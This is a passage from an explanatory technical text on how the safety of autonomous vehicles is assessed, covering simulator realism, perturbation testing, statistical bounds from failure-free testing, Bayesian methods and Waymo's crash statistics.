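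The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), explains how the simulated drivers came to crash at a realistic rate. Each driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers compared the resulting crashes with real crash statistics and multiplied the probability of each type of error by a factor between 0.5 and 2 to bring the two closer. They then reran the simulation and repeated the adjustment. The simulated drivers ended up with 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00, but this agreement is partly a result of the tuning. It also doesn't show that people would drive the same way around a car that behaves as oddly as Autoware did.

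To create danger, the test selects the vehicle most likely to crash into the car. It estimates that likelihood from how a human would drive the car, since the testers treat Autoware as a black box. A failure specific to Autoware could therefore happen where the test predicts no danger. To limit the effect of such errors, the method also includes some ordinary behaviour, as a defensive mixture does.

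Some of the problems it found were specific to Autoware. In one roundabout, the car replanned its path around a vehicle that had edged in, and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. At a green light, the car stopped for a vehicle approaching from the side, because its prediction software ignored the red light facing that vehicle.

An error of 10% or even 50% in the estimate would hardly matter when the car is 1,000 times worse than a human driver. Failures in such a car also aren't rare. By the Monte Carlo formula, plain simulation could measure their rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for a good car, where accuracy matters most.

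The estimate also leaves out some causes of crashes. The simulation gave Autoware the true position of every object, so missed detections could not cause a crash. The operational design domain was daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather, so the estimate does not include crashes caused by fog.

### How much fog to assume

Every estimate in this section assumes that the frequency of each condition is known. Multiplying each condition's frequency by the car's failure rate in that condition, then adding the results, gives the overall failure rate. The figures below are invented.

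| Condition | Share of driving | Failures per million km in that condition | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Rain | 5% | 2 | 0.10 |
| Fog | 1% | 60 | 0.60 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.17 |

If the tester assumes that fog makes up 0.5% of driving instead of 1%, the contribution from fog falls from 0.60 to 0.30. The overall rate falls by about a quarter, to 0.87, although the car is the same. Running more simulations reduces the random error but not this difference.

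Other assumptions have a larger effect. In the example where the car collides if its distance error exceeds 5, suppose the real standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1. The collision rate is then 2.7 in a million instead of 0.29, nearly ten times as high, because a rare failure depends on the far end of the distribution. Few engineers have enough data to rule out a 10% mistake in a sensor's standard deviation, and data on errors five standard deviations out is even scarcer.

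The estimate also depends on how conditions combine. If fog makes up 1% of driving and darkness 20%, a tester who treats them as independent will put foggy darkness at 0.2%. If half of all fog occurs in the dark, the true figure is 0.5%. When Liu and colleagues tune their simulated drivers, they assume that the crash rate is proportional to the frequency of each human error, and they acknowledge that this holds only for small adjustments. If a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, halving the frequency of inattention would cut the crash rate to a quarter rather than half.

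DNV, an assurance company that took part in Dietrich and colleagues' work, describes their method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It says that the guarantee holds only if the assumed operating conditions and the simulator are right, but argues that a conditional result is still valuable when the assumptions are explicit enough for others to challenge. In practice, this means publishing a range of failure rates. In the fog example, the overall rate is 0.87 failures per million kilometres if fog makes up 0.5% of driving and 1.77 if it makes up 2%.

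With importance sampling, the tester can calculate such a range without new simulations by multiplying the weight of every foggy run by 0.5 or 2 and adjusting the other weights to match. This works only if the test included fog.

An operator can replace assumed frequencies with counts from its own fleet, which works well for common conditions such as rain. But the Monte Carlo formula applies to those counts too. If the fleet encounters thick fog and a closed lane together on four separate occasions in a year, the estimated frequency of that combination has a relative error of about 50%, and more simulation will not reduce it.

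## Whether simulated results hold in the real world

A car can pass simulated tests that it would fail on the road if the simulated world is easier than the real one. It can also fail tests that it would pass on the road, because the simulated world is harder or wrong, and engineers then spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call these errors false confidence and false alarms. False confidence is more dangerous, and a high rate of agreement between simulated and real results can hide it. If a car would fail 5 of 100 scenarios on the road but passes all 100 in simulation, the simulated result is right 95% of the time even though the simulation missed every failure.

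### Four kinds of simulator error

| What is wrong | Example | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The simulated lidar has no stray reflections from a wet road | Degraded and contradictory information |
| Vehicle physics | Simulated tyres grip better than real ones | Extreme conditions, and emergency stops after a sensor fails |
| Other people's behaviour | Simulated drivers always brake in time for a stopped car | Extreme conditions, fallbacks, and conflicts that involve gestures |
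| Frequency of events | Fog is half as common as in reality | Estimated failure rates, but not the result of any single test |

A missing camera image is easy to simulate, because a black picture is the same in a simulator as on the road. Timing is harder to simulate, because a desktop computer may meet the software's time limits when the car's computers don't. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports that neural networks can behave differently once engineers compress them to fit a vehicle's hardware. The engineers interviewed thought that a simulator could be good enough for testing a planner but unsuitable for testing perception.

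Contradictory information is hard to simulate realistically, mainly because a simulator usually produces the camera image and the lidar data from the same perfect scene. The two therefore agree better than real sensors do. Testers can add conflicts, but only of kinds they have thought of.

Extreme conditions put the car near its physical limits, where a small error in the simulated physics can reverse the result. At 15 metres per second, the simulated car in the earlier braking examples just avoids a pedestrian who steps out 19 metres ahead. If the real car brakes at 7 metres per second squared instead of the simulated 8, it hits the pedestrian at 4.7 metres per second. If the pedestrian were 40 metres ahead, the car would stop in time at either rate.

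Research has concentrated on sensor data. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed, 84 dealt only with perception, 21 only with the vehicle's physical response and 15 only with the behaviour of other road users. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. More realistic images don't necessarily change how a car drives, so a study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images would change any test result.

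### Matched tests with a model car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same tests in a simulator and with a small model car on an indoor track. One driving system was a single neural network that steered from camera images, and the other located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The harder track had one obstacle on a bend and another just after the bend. The table shows how many runs ended in failure.

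| Test | Real car and sensors | Simulator only | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car and sensors, simulated objects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |

The same simulator produced false alarms for the camera network and false confidence for the other system. In the unfamiliar room, it produced false confidence for the camera network too.

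To find the cause, the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in the simulator and on the real track, so its real-world failures had come from perception. They had not appeared in the simulator because its sensor data was clean. The simulated physics was also wrong. At the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% farther than the real one, and its left-turn radius was about 1.0 metre instead of 1.8. Using a real car with simulated sensor data removed most of the physics error but only partly corrected the results, which suggests that sensor data mattered more here.

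The numbers are small. Even if the depth-sensor system were equally likely to fail in simulation and on the real car, all four failures would have happened on the real car about one time in 26.

### 72 disturbances on a real street

The same group later used a full-size Volkswagen in its tests. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, tests 72 artificial disturbances of sensor data. Of these, 41 alter camera images at five levels of severity, with effects such as blur, glare, snowflakes and shifted colours. The other 31 alter lidar data at three levels, with effects such as fog, missing beams and ghost points.

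Again there were two driving systems. A neural network steered from camera images, while Autoware Mini, a modular system, grouped lidar points into obstacles and planned a path around them. The researchers tested them in three stages:

1. **On recordings.** They disturbed the data from a 128-second drive (3,840 images and 640 lidar scans) and compared the steering commands or detected obstacles with those from the clean data.
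2. **On the car's computers.** They replayed the recordings to see which disturbances the computers could add in time, within 33 milliseconds for an image or 200 for a lidar scan. Five camera and 11 lidar disturbances were too slow. One detailed snow simulation took over half a minute per scan.
3. **On the road.** The car drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street, or most of it, while software disturbed the live sensor data. The street had parked cars and three bends but no lane markings, junctions or pedestrian crossings. The researchers began with the highest severity and lowered it until the car finished the route.

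The researchers also wrote simpler weather simulations because the detailed ones were so slow. In these, a lidar point at distance *d* is kept with probability *e*^(−*αd*), where *α* sets the severity. With *α* = 0.02 per metre, 82% of points at 10 metres are kept, but only 37% at 50 metres. The simpler rain and fog simulations ran fast enough and also removed more detections than the detailed ones.

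On the road, 15 of the 36 camera disturbances and 16 of the 20 lidar disturbances caused at least one failure. Results from the recordings predicted poorly which disturbances would cause failures. The steering errors below are in degrees of steering-wheel angle, calculated from the published mean squared errors at the worst severity.

| Camera disturbance | Typical steering error on recordings | Result on the road |
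|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 138° | Steering too erratic to begin the route, except at the lowest severity |
| Raindrops | 79° | Finished at the highest severity |
| Histogram equalisation (stretched contrast) | 65° | Finished at the highest severity, with very jerky steering |
| Glass blur | 41° | Turned too sharply at the three highest severities |
| Pixelation | 36° | Turned too sharply at the highest severity, after 72% of the route |
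| High-pass filter (keeps edges and fine detail) | 18° | Collided at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |

The lidar system's results were at least as surprising. The car failed at all three severities of impulse noise, which shifts scattered points, even though this noise never removed more than about 5% of detections. When points were randomly thinned instead, the car finished even at the highest severity, despite losing up to 35% of detections.

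Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco noticed that parked cars sometimes vanished from the detections for a few scans and then came back, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. A detection rate doesn't capture this, because it is the same whatever order the misses come in. Suppose the software misses an obstacle in 5 of 100 scans. At 20 km/h and five scans a second, the car moves 1.1 metres between scans. Five separate misses may do no harm, but with five in a row the car travels more than 5 metres without detecting the obstacle.

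The average squared steering error on a recording doesn't show how far the car would drift, because the car's path is fixed. If an error points the car 2° too far to the right for three seconds at 20 km/h, the car drifts 58 centimetres towards the parked cars. If the error instead alternates between 2° left and 2° right, the drift mostly cancels out, but the average squared error is the same.

Results on the recordings were somewhat related to failures on the road. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with failure on the road was 0.56 for steering error on recordings and 0.40 for lost lidar detections. That is high enough to help choose which disturbances to test first, but too low to justify skipping a road test because a disturbance looked mild.

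### Real mud and raindrops

The researchers also drove the street under bad conditions in the real world, three times in each condition, with the original camera network and with a copy they had trained further on artificially disturbed images.

| Condition | Original network: runs completed | Retrained network: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
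| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Low sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Many of the artificial disturbances don't look much like real weather, but they were evidently good enough for training. They were less reliable for testing. The original network finished its run with artificial raindrops at the highest severity but failed every run with real ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the real-weather runs used the full street and the earlier test used only part of it, but an engineer who relied on the artificial test would have been overconfident in the network.

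The study tested only two systems on one street, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions. The camera network had trained on 150 drives along the same street, so it might do worse elsewhere. The tests were run at 20 km/h with no junctions, so they reveal little about traffic lights, crossing pedestrians or braking from high speed. The two systems differ in both sensors and design, so the study can't show whether the camera or the single-network design made the steering so fragile. Most settings seem to have been tested on the road only once, and a car that finishes one run might fail the next. The ranking of disturbances may therefore not carry over to other cars, but the mismatch between recordings and driving probably will, because it comes from testing without feedback.

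The road stage also used artificial faults, so most of the study doesn't test whether simulated damage resembles real damage. Tian and colleagues did test this, and their real car reproduced 60% to 92% of the selected failures.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Estimating a failure rate in simulation requires a different check, because the simulated rate has to be close to the real one even if individual runs differ. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose a measure called Risk Estimation Fidelity. The tester chooses a tolerance *ε* and a small error probability *α*. The simulator passes if

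Pr(|*s* − *r*| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*

where *r* is the failure rate estimated from real scenarios and *s* is the rate estimated from simulated ones.

In their example, a "failure" is a near-miss, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required probability is 95%. The car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%), a difference of 1.15 points. The standard deviation of that difference is

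√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) = 0.0088

or 0.88 points. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the probability that it lies within 2 points either way is 83%, so the simulator fails. Zhao and colleagues then try two remedies, again with invented figures.

| Simulated scenarios | Near-misses | Simulated rate | Probability of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% | Fail |
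| 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% | Fail |
| 2,000, with an improved simulator | 58 | 2.90% | 95.1% | Pass |

The two estimates can differ because of chance variation in the real sample, chance variation in the simulated sample, and the simulator's own bias. Running more simulations reduces only the chance variation in the simulated sample. If the simulated rate stayed at 2.55%, even an unlimited number of runs would raise the probability of agreement only to about 92%, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 500 real scenarios. The improved simulator passed with 58 near-misses and would have failed with 57.

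The method works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose a crash happens once in a million scenarios. The 500 real scenarios and 2,000 simulated ones will almost certainly contain no crashes. Both estimated rates and the calculated standard deviation are then zero, so the simulator passes however inaccurate it is. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also too large to be useful, since it is 20,000 times the crash rate. With a more useful tolerance of half the crash rate, even a perfect simulator would need about 15 million real scenarios to pass. Those would contain about 15 crashes, enough to estimate the rate roughly without a simulator.

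Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that small samples will usually contain no failures and that the normal approximation then no longer holds. They suggest combining the test results with evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models, using a Bayesian calculation that they have yet to develop. Near-misses happen often enough to be counted, but a simulator that predicts them accurately could still be wrong about crashes, which depend more on how the car behaves at its physical limits. The current test penalises missed hazards and false alarms equally, and Zhao and colleagues want a future version to penalise missed hazards more.

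### Comparing drives in pairs

Two equal failure rates can also come from different failures. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, gives the example of a vehicle that brakes hard in simulation because it detects pedestrians who aren't there, and on the road because of scraps of tyre. Urtasun's company Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, therefore compares drives in pairs. It recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same driving software there, and measures how far the two paths differ. The score is

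(1 − average relative distance) × 100

and Waabi reports 99.7%. This is a better check than comparing overall rates, but the average can hide the cases that matter. If 99 drives match perfectly and one differs by 30%, the score is still 99.7%. Urtasun also doesn't state what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, an error of 0.3% over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, which is a large part of a lane. The published examples are ordinary motorway manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for merging traffic.

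Pairing also requires a real drive to copy, and for the rarest events there isn't one.

### Generated floods and tornadoes

A generative world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes change and produces new sensor data in response to a car's actions. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one based on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can request a scene in ordinary language, and the model generates camera images and lidar data for it. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

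Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. It also works better when the simulated car leaves the route of a recorded drive. Simulators that only reconstruct a recording have no data for what the car would have seen from elsewhere, so their images break down. The generative model fills the gap with plausible images, which may not be accurate.

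A simulated flood has to be accurate in ways that video doesn't show. Smooth water reflects much of a laser beam away from the car, so a flooded road can appear as a hole in lidar data. The water's depth determines whether the car can drive through, and the tyres may lose their grip. Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar data from what it had learned from video, but that doesn't establish that the lidar data for a flood is correct.

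Waymo's account includes no measured comparison between its simulations and a real flood or tornado. Waymo says the most realistic simulations come from converting real footage, such as a dashcam video. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo defends its approach by citing its safety record over 127 million driverless miles, and says internal benchmarks show its model has "the highest level of realism to date". Waabi cites its 99.7% figure. Philip Koopman, who also criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, objects, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

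Neither answer is evidence about floods, because the safety record measures how the cars drive on real roads, mostly in ordinary conditions, and the benchmarks aren't public. Waymo's cars have since had trouble with real floodwater, as when one stopped in a flooded San Francisco crossing in November. Waymo may never have simulated a similar situation, so these incidents don't show that the generated floods were unrealistic. But sensor recordings from the incidents would provide some of the ground truth that Koopman asks for.

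Independent tests of other world models show why appearance is a poor guide. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two publicly available driving models, Vista and Epona. They commanded 400 manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping, and used another network to work out what the car in each generated video had done.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
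|---|---|---|
| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151 | 159 |
| Carried out the commanded manoeuvre (chance: 12.5%) | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.6 m | 2.4 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's videos looked slightly more realistic, but Epona followed commands much better. The car in the braking example needs about 2.2 seconds to stop from 15 metres per second, so Vista's simulated car would typically be well off course before it stopped. The network used to evaluate the videos has an error of about 0.8 metres on real footage, which is too small to explain the difference between the models. Two models are too few to show how often appearance and accuracy diverge, and neither result applies directly to Waymo's model.

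A likely reason for such errors is that world models learn mostly from ordinary driving. Few recordings show a driver swerving on a flooded road, so the model has little basis for predicting what happens if the car under test does so. Oefinger and colleagues propose that developers provide evidence in five stages before anyone relies on a world model's test results:

- The generated scenes look plausible and stay stable.
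- The scenes respond to the car's actions.
- The developer states the conditions and length of time for which the responses are valid, and the simulator refuses to run outside them.
- Testers can tell a failure of the simulator from a failure of the car.
- Within the stated conditions, simulated results match real ones.

They measured only the first two stages and part of the third, and the later ones need real-world data.

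Testers can collect some real-world data on floods. They could cover part of a test track with 10, 20 and 40 centimetres of water, record it with the car's own cameras and lidar, and compare the recordings with generated versions of the same scene. They could then drive through the shallow water to check the simulated physics. They can't stage a tornado, but they can check flying debris, thick dust and strong side winds separately. Without such checks, a safe drive through a generated storm is very weak evidence that the car would survive a real one, though a crash is still worth investigating because engineers can examine what the software did wrong.

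## How much safety failure-free testing can demonstrate

Testing on real roads avoids the errors of simulators, but a collision-free record proves less than it seems to. A car with a dangerously high collision rate of one in 2,000 turns would still have a 61% chance of making 1,000 turns at real junctions without a collision.

### Three divided by the failure rate

If each trial fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

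*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Showing with 95% confidence that a car hits someone in fewer than one turn in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 turns without a collision. "95% confidence" means that a car with a failure rate of *p* or worse would complete that many turns without a collision at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before the test.

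One failure during the test raises the amount of testing required from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, and two raise it to 6.3/*p*. A tester who instead restarts the count after each failure will eventually pass any car, even an unsafe one.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applies the formula to road deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

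The 275 million miles is a minimum, and even cars safer than human drivers would often fail the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would mean driving until about 96 deaths had occurred. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

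Injuries are much more common than deaths, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. The 100 cars could drive that in about two months. This difference still determines what robotaxi companies can claim.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a stricter target, usually requiring critical systems on airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one unit or 342 years for a thousand running at once.

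Even if this requirement is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

Fixing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forwards can also require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applies this method to data from an experimental program. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of them would take over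 300,000 years.

Progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

They also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should expect after *t*₀ hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is

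*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a 10% chance of another 9,000. Such an observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the system a 50% chance of a billion more.

### Why backup programs don't multiply reliability

A common proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Each version's own error rate is easy to measure, so getting this number doesn't require 100 million hours of testing.

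As with three voting sensors, the calculation is valid only if failures are independent. If they aren't, the chance of a failure in any given hour could be from zero to about 1%, according to Butler and Finelli.

Testing for independence runs into the original problem, because it requires measuring the rate of joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year-long test has a 92% chance of producing no joint failure. An engineer who takes that result as proof of independence will claim a joint failure rate of three in 100 million hours, which is over 300 times too low.

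Where failures are common enough to count, the evidence suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than independence would predict.

An error in a shared specification can make versions written by separate teams fail together, as the earlier example of the flight computers on Qantas flight 72 showed. Littlewood and Strigini describe a less obvious cause. Even without a shared error, versions can fail together because some inputs are harder than others. In an invented example, one input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two versions independently fails on half the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input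 in 4 million. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is one input in 4,000, a thousand times as often.

Experiments do suggest that a second version improves reliability, but nobody can get the size of the improvement by multiplying.

### Starting with some confidence

All these calculations leave out what engineers know before the test begins. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate and updating those probabilities with the test results. But engineers can rarely justify a complete set of initial probabilities, and when failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of these probabilities can determine the answer.

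Conservative Bayesian Inference requires the engineer to state only one belief, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its goal". Of all the sets of probabilities that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to the RAND problem, with the goal of a car 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses it is only slightly worse than human drivers, which makes it hard to detect through testing.

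| | Car meets the goal | Car is slightly worse than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 0.0109 | 1.09 |
| Probability before the test | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of 69 million miles without a death | 99% | 47% |
| Probability after the test | 95% | 5% |

An engineer who is already 90% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence, a quarter of RAND's figure. The test adds only five percentage points to the engineer's confidence. An engineer who starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

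By the same formula, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The increase is this large because the method has to allow for the possibility that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

The saving therefore depends on whether anyone can justify 90% confidence, before road testing, that a car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest adding a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. Such a subsystem would help with some failures, but it can't brake for a pedestrian that no sensor or software has detected. The researchers acknowledge that justifying enough confidence in driverless cars before testing is an unsolved problem.

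### Random miles and chosen scenarios

The failure-free bound also requires the trials to follow the operational profile, the distribution of situations the system meets in real use. Driving 275 million miles in dry weather without a failure does not show that a car is safe in snow. Littlewood and Strigini note the same problem in software, where an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody at the time knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. On roads, the profile also keeps changing as cities dig up streets and operators move into new districts.

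Mile-based testing follows the profile automatically, because the car meets situations as often as they occur. In scenario-based testing, engineers divide the possible situations into types and run a set number of tests on each. Zhao and colleagues, whose measure of simulation fidelity appeared earlier, compare how much each approach improves safety if engineers fix what they find. They assume a single flaw that causes a failure in a share *q* of real situations. After *t* random tests, the expected failure rate is

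*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*

because the flaw survives only if every test misses it. In scenario-based testing, the chance that every test misses it depends on how often each type of scenario triggers the flaw and how many tests that type gets.

As an example with invented figures, suppose engineers can run 10,000 tests, there are 100 types of situation, and the flaw affects one type, where it causes a failure 1% of the time. That type might be a police traffic break in the rare case below, and following another car through town in the common case.

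| | Rare: 0.01% of situations | Common: 20% of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per million situations before testing | 1 | 2,000 |
| Tests of the affected type, mile-based | 1 | 2,000 |
| Tests of the affected type, scenario-based | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of finding the flaw, mile-based | 1% | Over 99.99% |
| Chance of finding the flaw, scenario-based | 63% | 63% |
| Expected failures per million afterwards, mile-based | 0.99 | Almost 0 |
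| Expected failures per million afterwards, scenario-based | 0.37 | 732 |

Scenario-based testing gives every type of situation 1% of the tests, so it works better than mile-based testing if the affected type makes up less than 1% of real situations, and worse if it makes up more. The wrong choice matters more in the common case, where scenario-based testing leaves 732 failures per million and mile-based testing leaves almost none.

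Some flaws, such as a memory error that occasionally drops a camera frame, could appear in any type of situation. For these, scenario-based testing has an advantage only if the chosen scenarios trigger the flaw more often than ordinary driving does. Scenarios in a clean simulator might well trigger it less often.

Real software has many flaws, and some cause failures far more often than others. A "5,000-year bug" is one that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. The term comes from E. Adams's 1980 study of large IBM systems. Littlewood and Strigini say that about a third of the bugs in some large systems are of this kind, while Zhao and colleagues, citing Adams, say over 60%.

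The number of bugs found is a poor measure of progress because some bugs cause failures far more often than others. If a search finds 100 bugs that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years, together they account for one failure every 50 years. A single bug that causes a failure every 5 years accounts for ten times as many, and random test driving tends to find that bug first.

A failure that is rare in one car can be frequent across a large fleet, though. Waymo has nearly 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). If 4,000 cars ran day and night, a bug that causes one failure per 5,000 years of operation would cause one somewhere in the fleet about every 15 months, and 100 such bugs would together cause a failure every four or five days.

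Unlike failure-free miles, failure-free scenario tests support a claim about one type of situation rather than about driving overall. If the car passes all 100 tests of a police traffic break, the tester can say that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such breaks, provided the tests resemble real ones. To turn these results into an overall failure rate, the tester also needs to know what share of driving each type of situation makes up, as in the earlier fog example.

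### Events nobody has seen yet

Neither kind of testing directly measures situations missing from both the list and the logs, but a method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates how often they will turn up. Dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations gives roughly the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into 600 kinds, of which 150 have occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. This estimate comes from treating each recorded event in turn as if it had come after the other 9,999. An event would then be of a new kind only if it were one of the 150 whose kind occurred once. If the fleet records 100 unusual events a day, engineers can expect one or two new kinds a day.

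The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be. It also depends on how finely engineers sort events. If a bicycle towing a canoe and a bicycle towing a ladder count as different kinds, more events will be the only one of their kind and the estimate will rise. The estimate also assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so it doesn't apply to a city where the fleet hasn't driven.

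Philip Koopman, the safety specialist quoted earlier on the San Francisco blackout, has argued that a heavy tail of rare events could defeat the usual cycle of driving, failing and fixing. A tail is heavy if events that are each very rare together make up a large share of the total. The example below compares two invented worlds in which cars meet surprises equally often. In each, engineers record 10 million miles of driving, then fix the software for every kind of surprise they saw.

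| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once in | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | Nearly all |
| Surprises per million miles before the fixes | 10 | 10 |
| Unfixed surprises per million miles afterwards | Almost 0 | 9.99 |

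The same effort spent on fixes solves the problem in the first world but achieves almost nothing in the second. An operator can tell which world it is in before fixing anything by using Good and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next surprise is new, which is close to zero in the first and close to 100% in the second. Real traffic is somewhere in between, and an operator could estimate where from its own logs.

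If the tail is heavy, the car has to cope with situations that its engineers haven't listed. They can make fixes that cover whole classes of surprise, or the car can detect that it is in trouble and switch to a fallback. The numbers above are based on the assumption that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise, but a car that learns to keep clear of any solid object will avoid the canoe without having seen one.

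### What 271 million miles support

Waymo has the largest driverless record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But those miles weren't free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but RAND's benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

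One death in 271 million miles supports only the claim that the death rate is below about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is higher than RAND's human rate of 1.09. RAND's rate covers all US roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets, so neither number can establish whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to make a separate claim about deaths.

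The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

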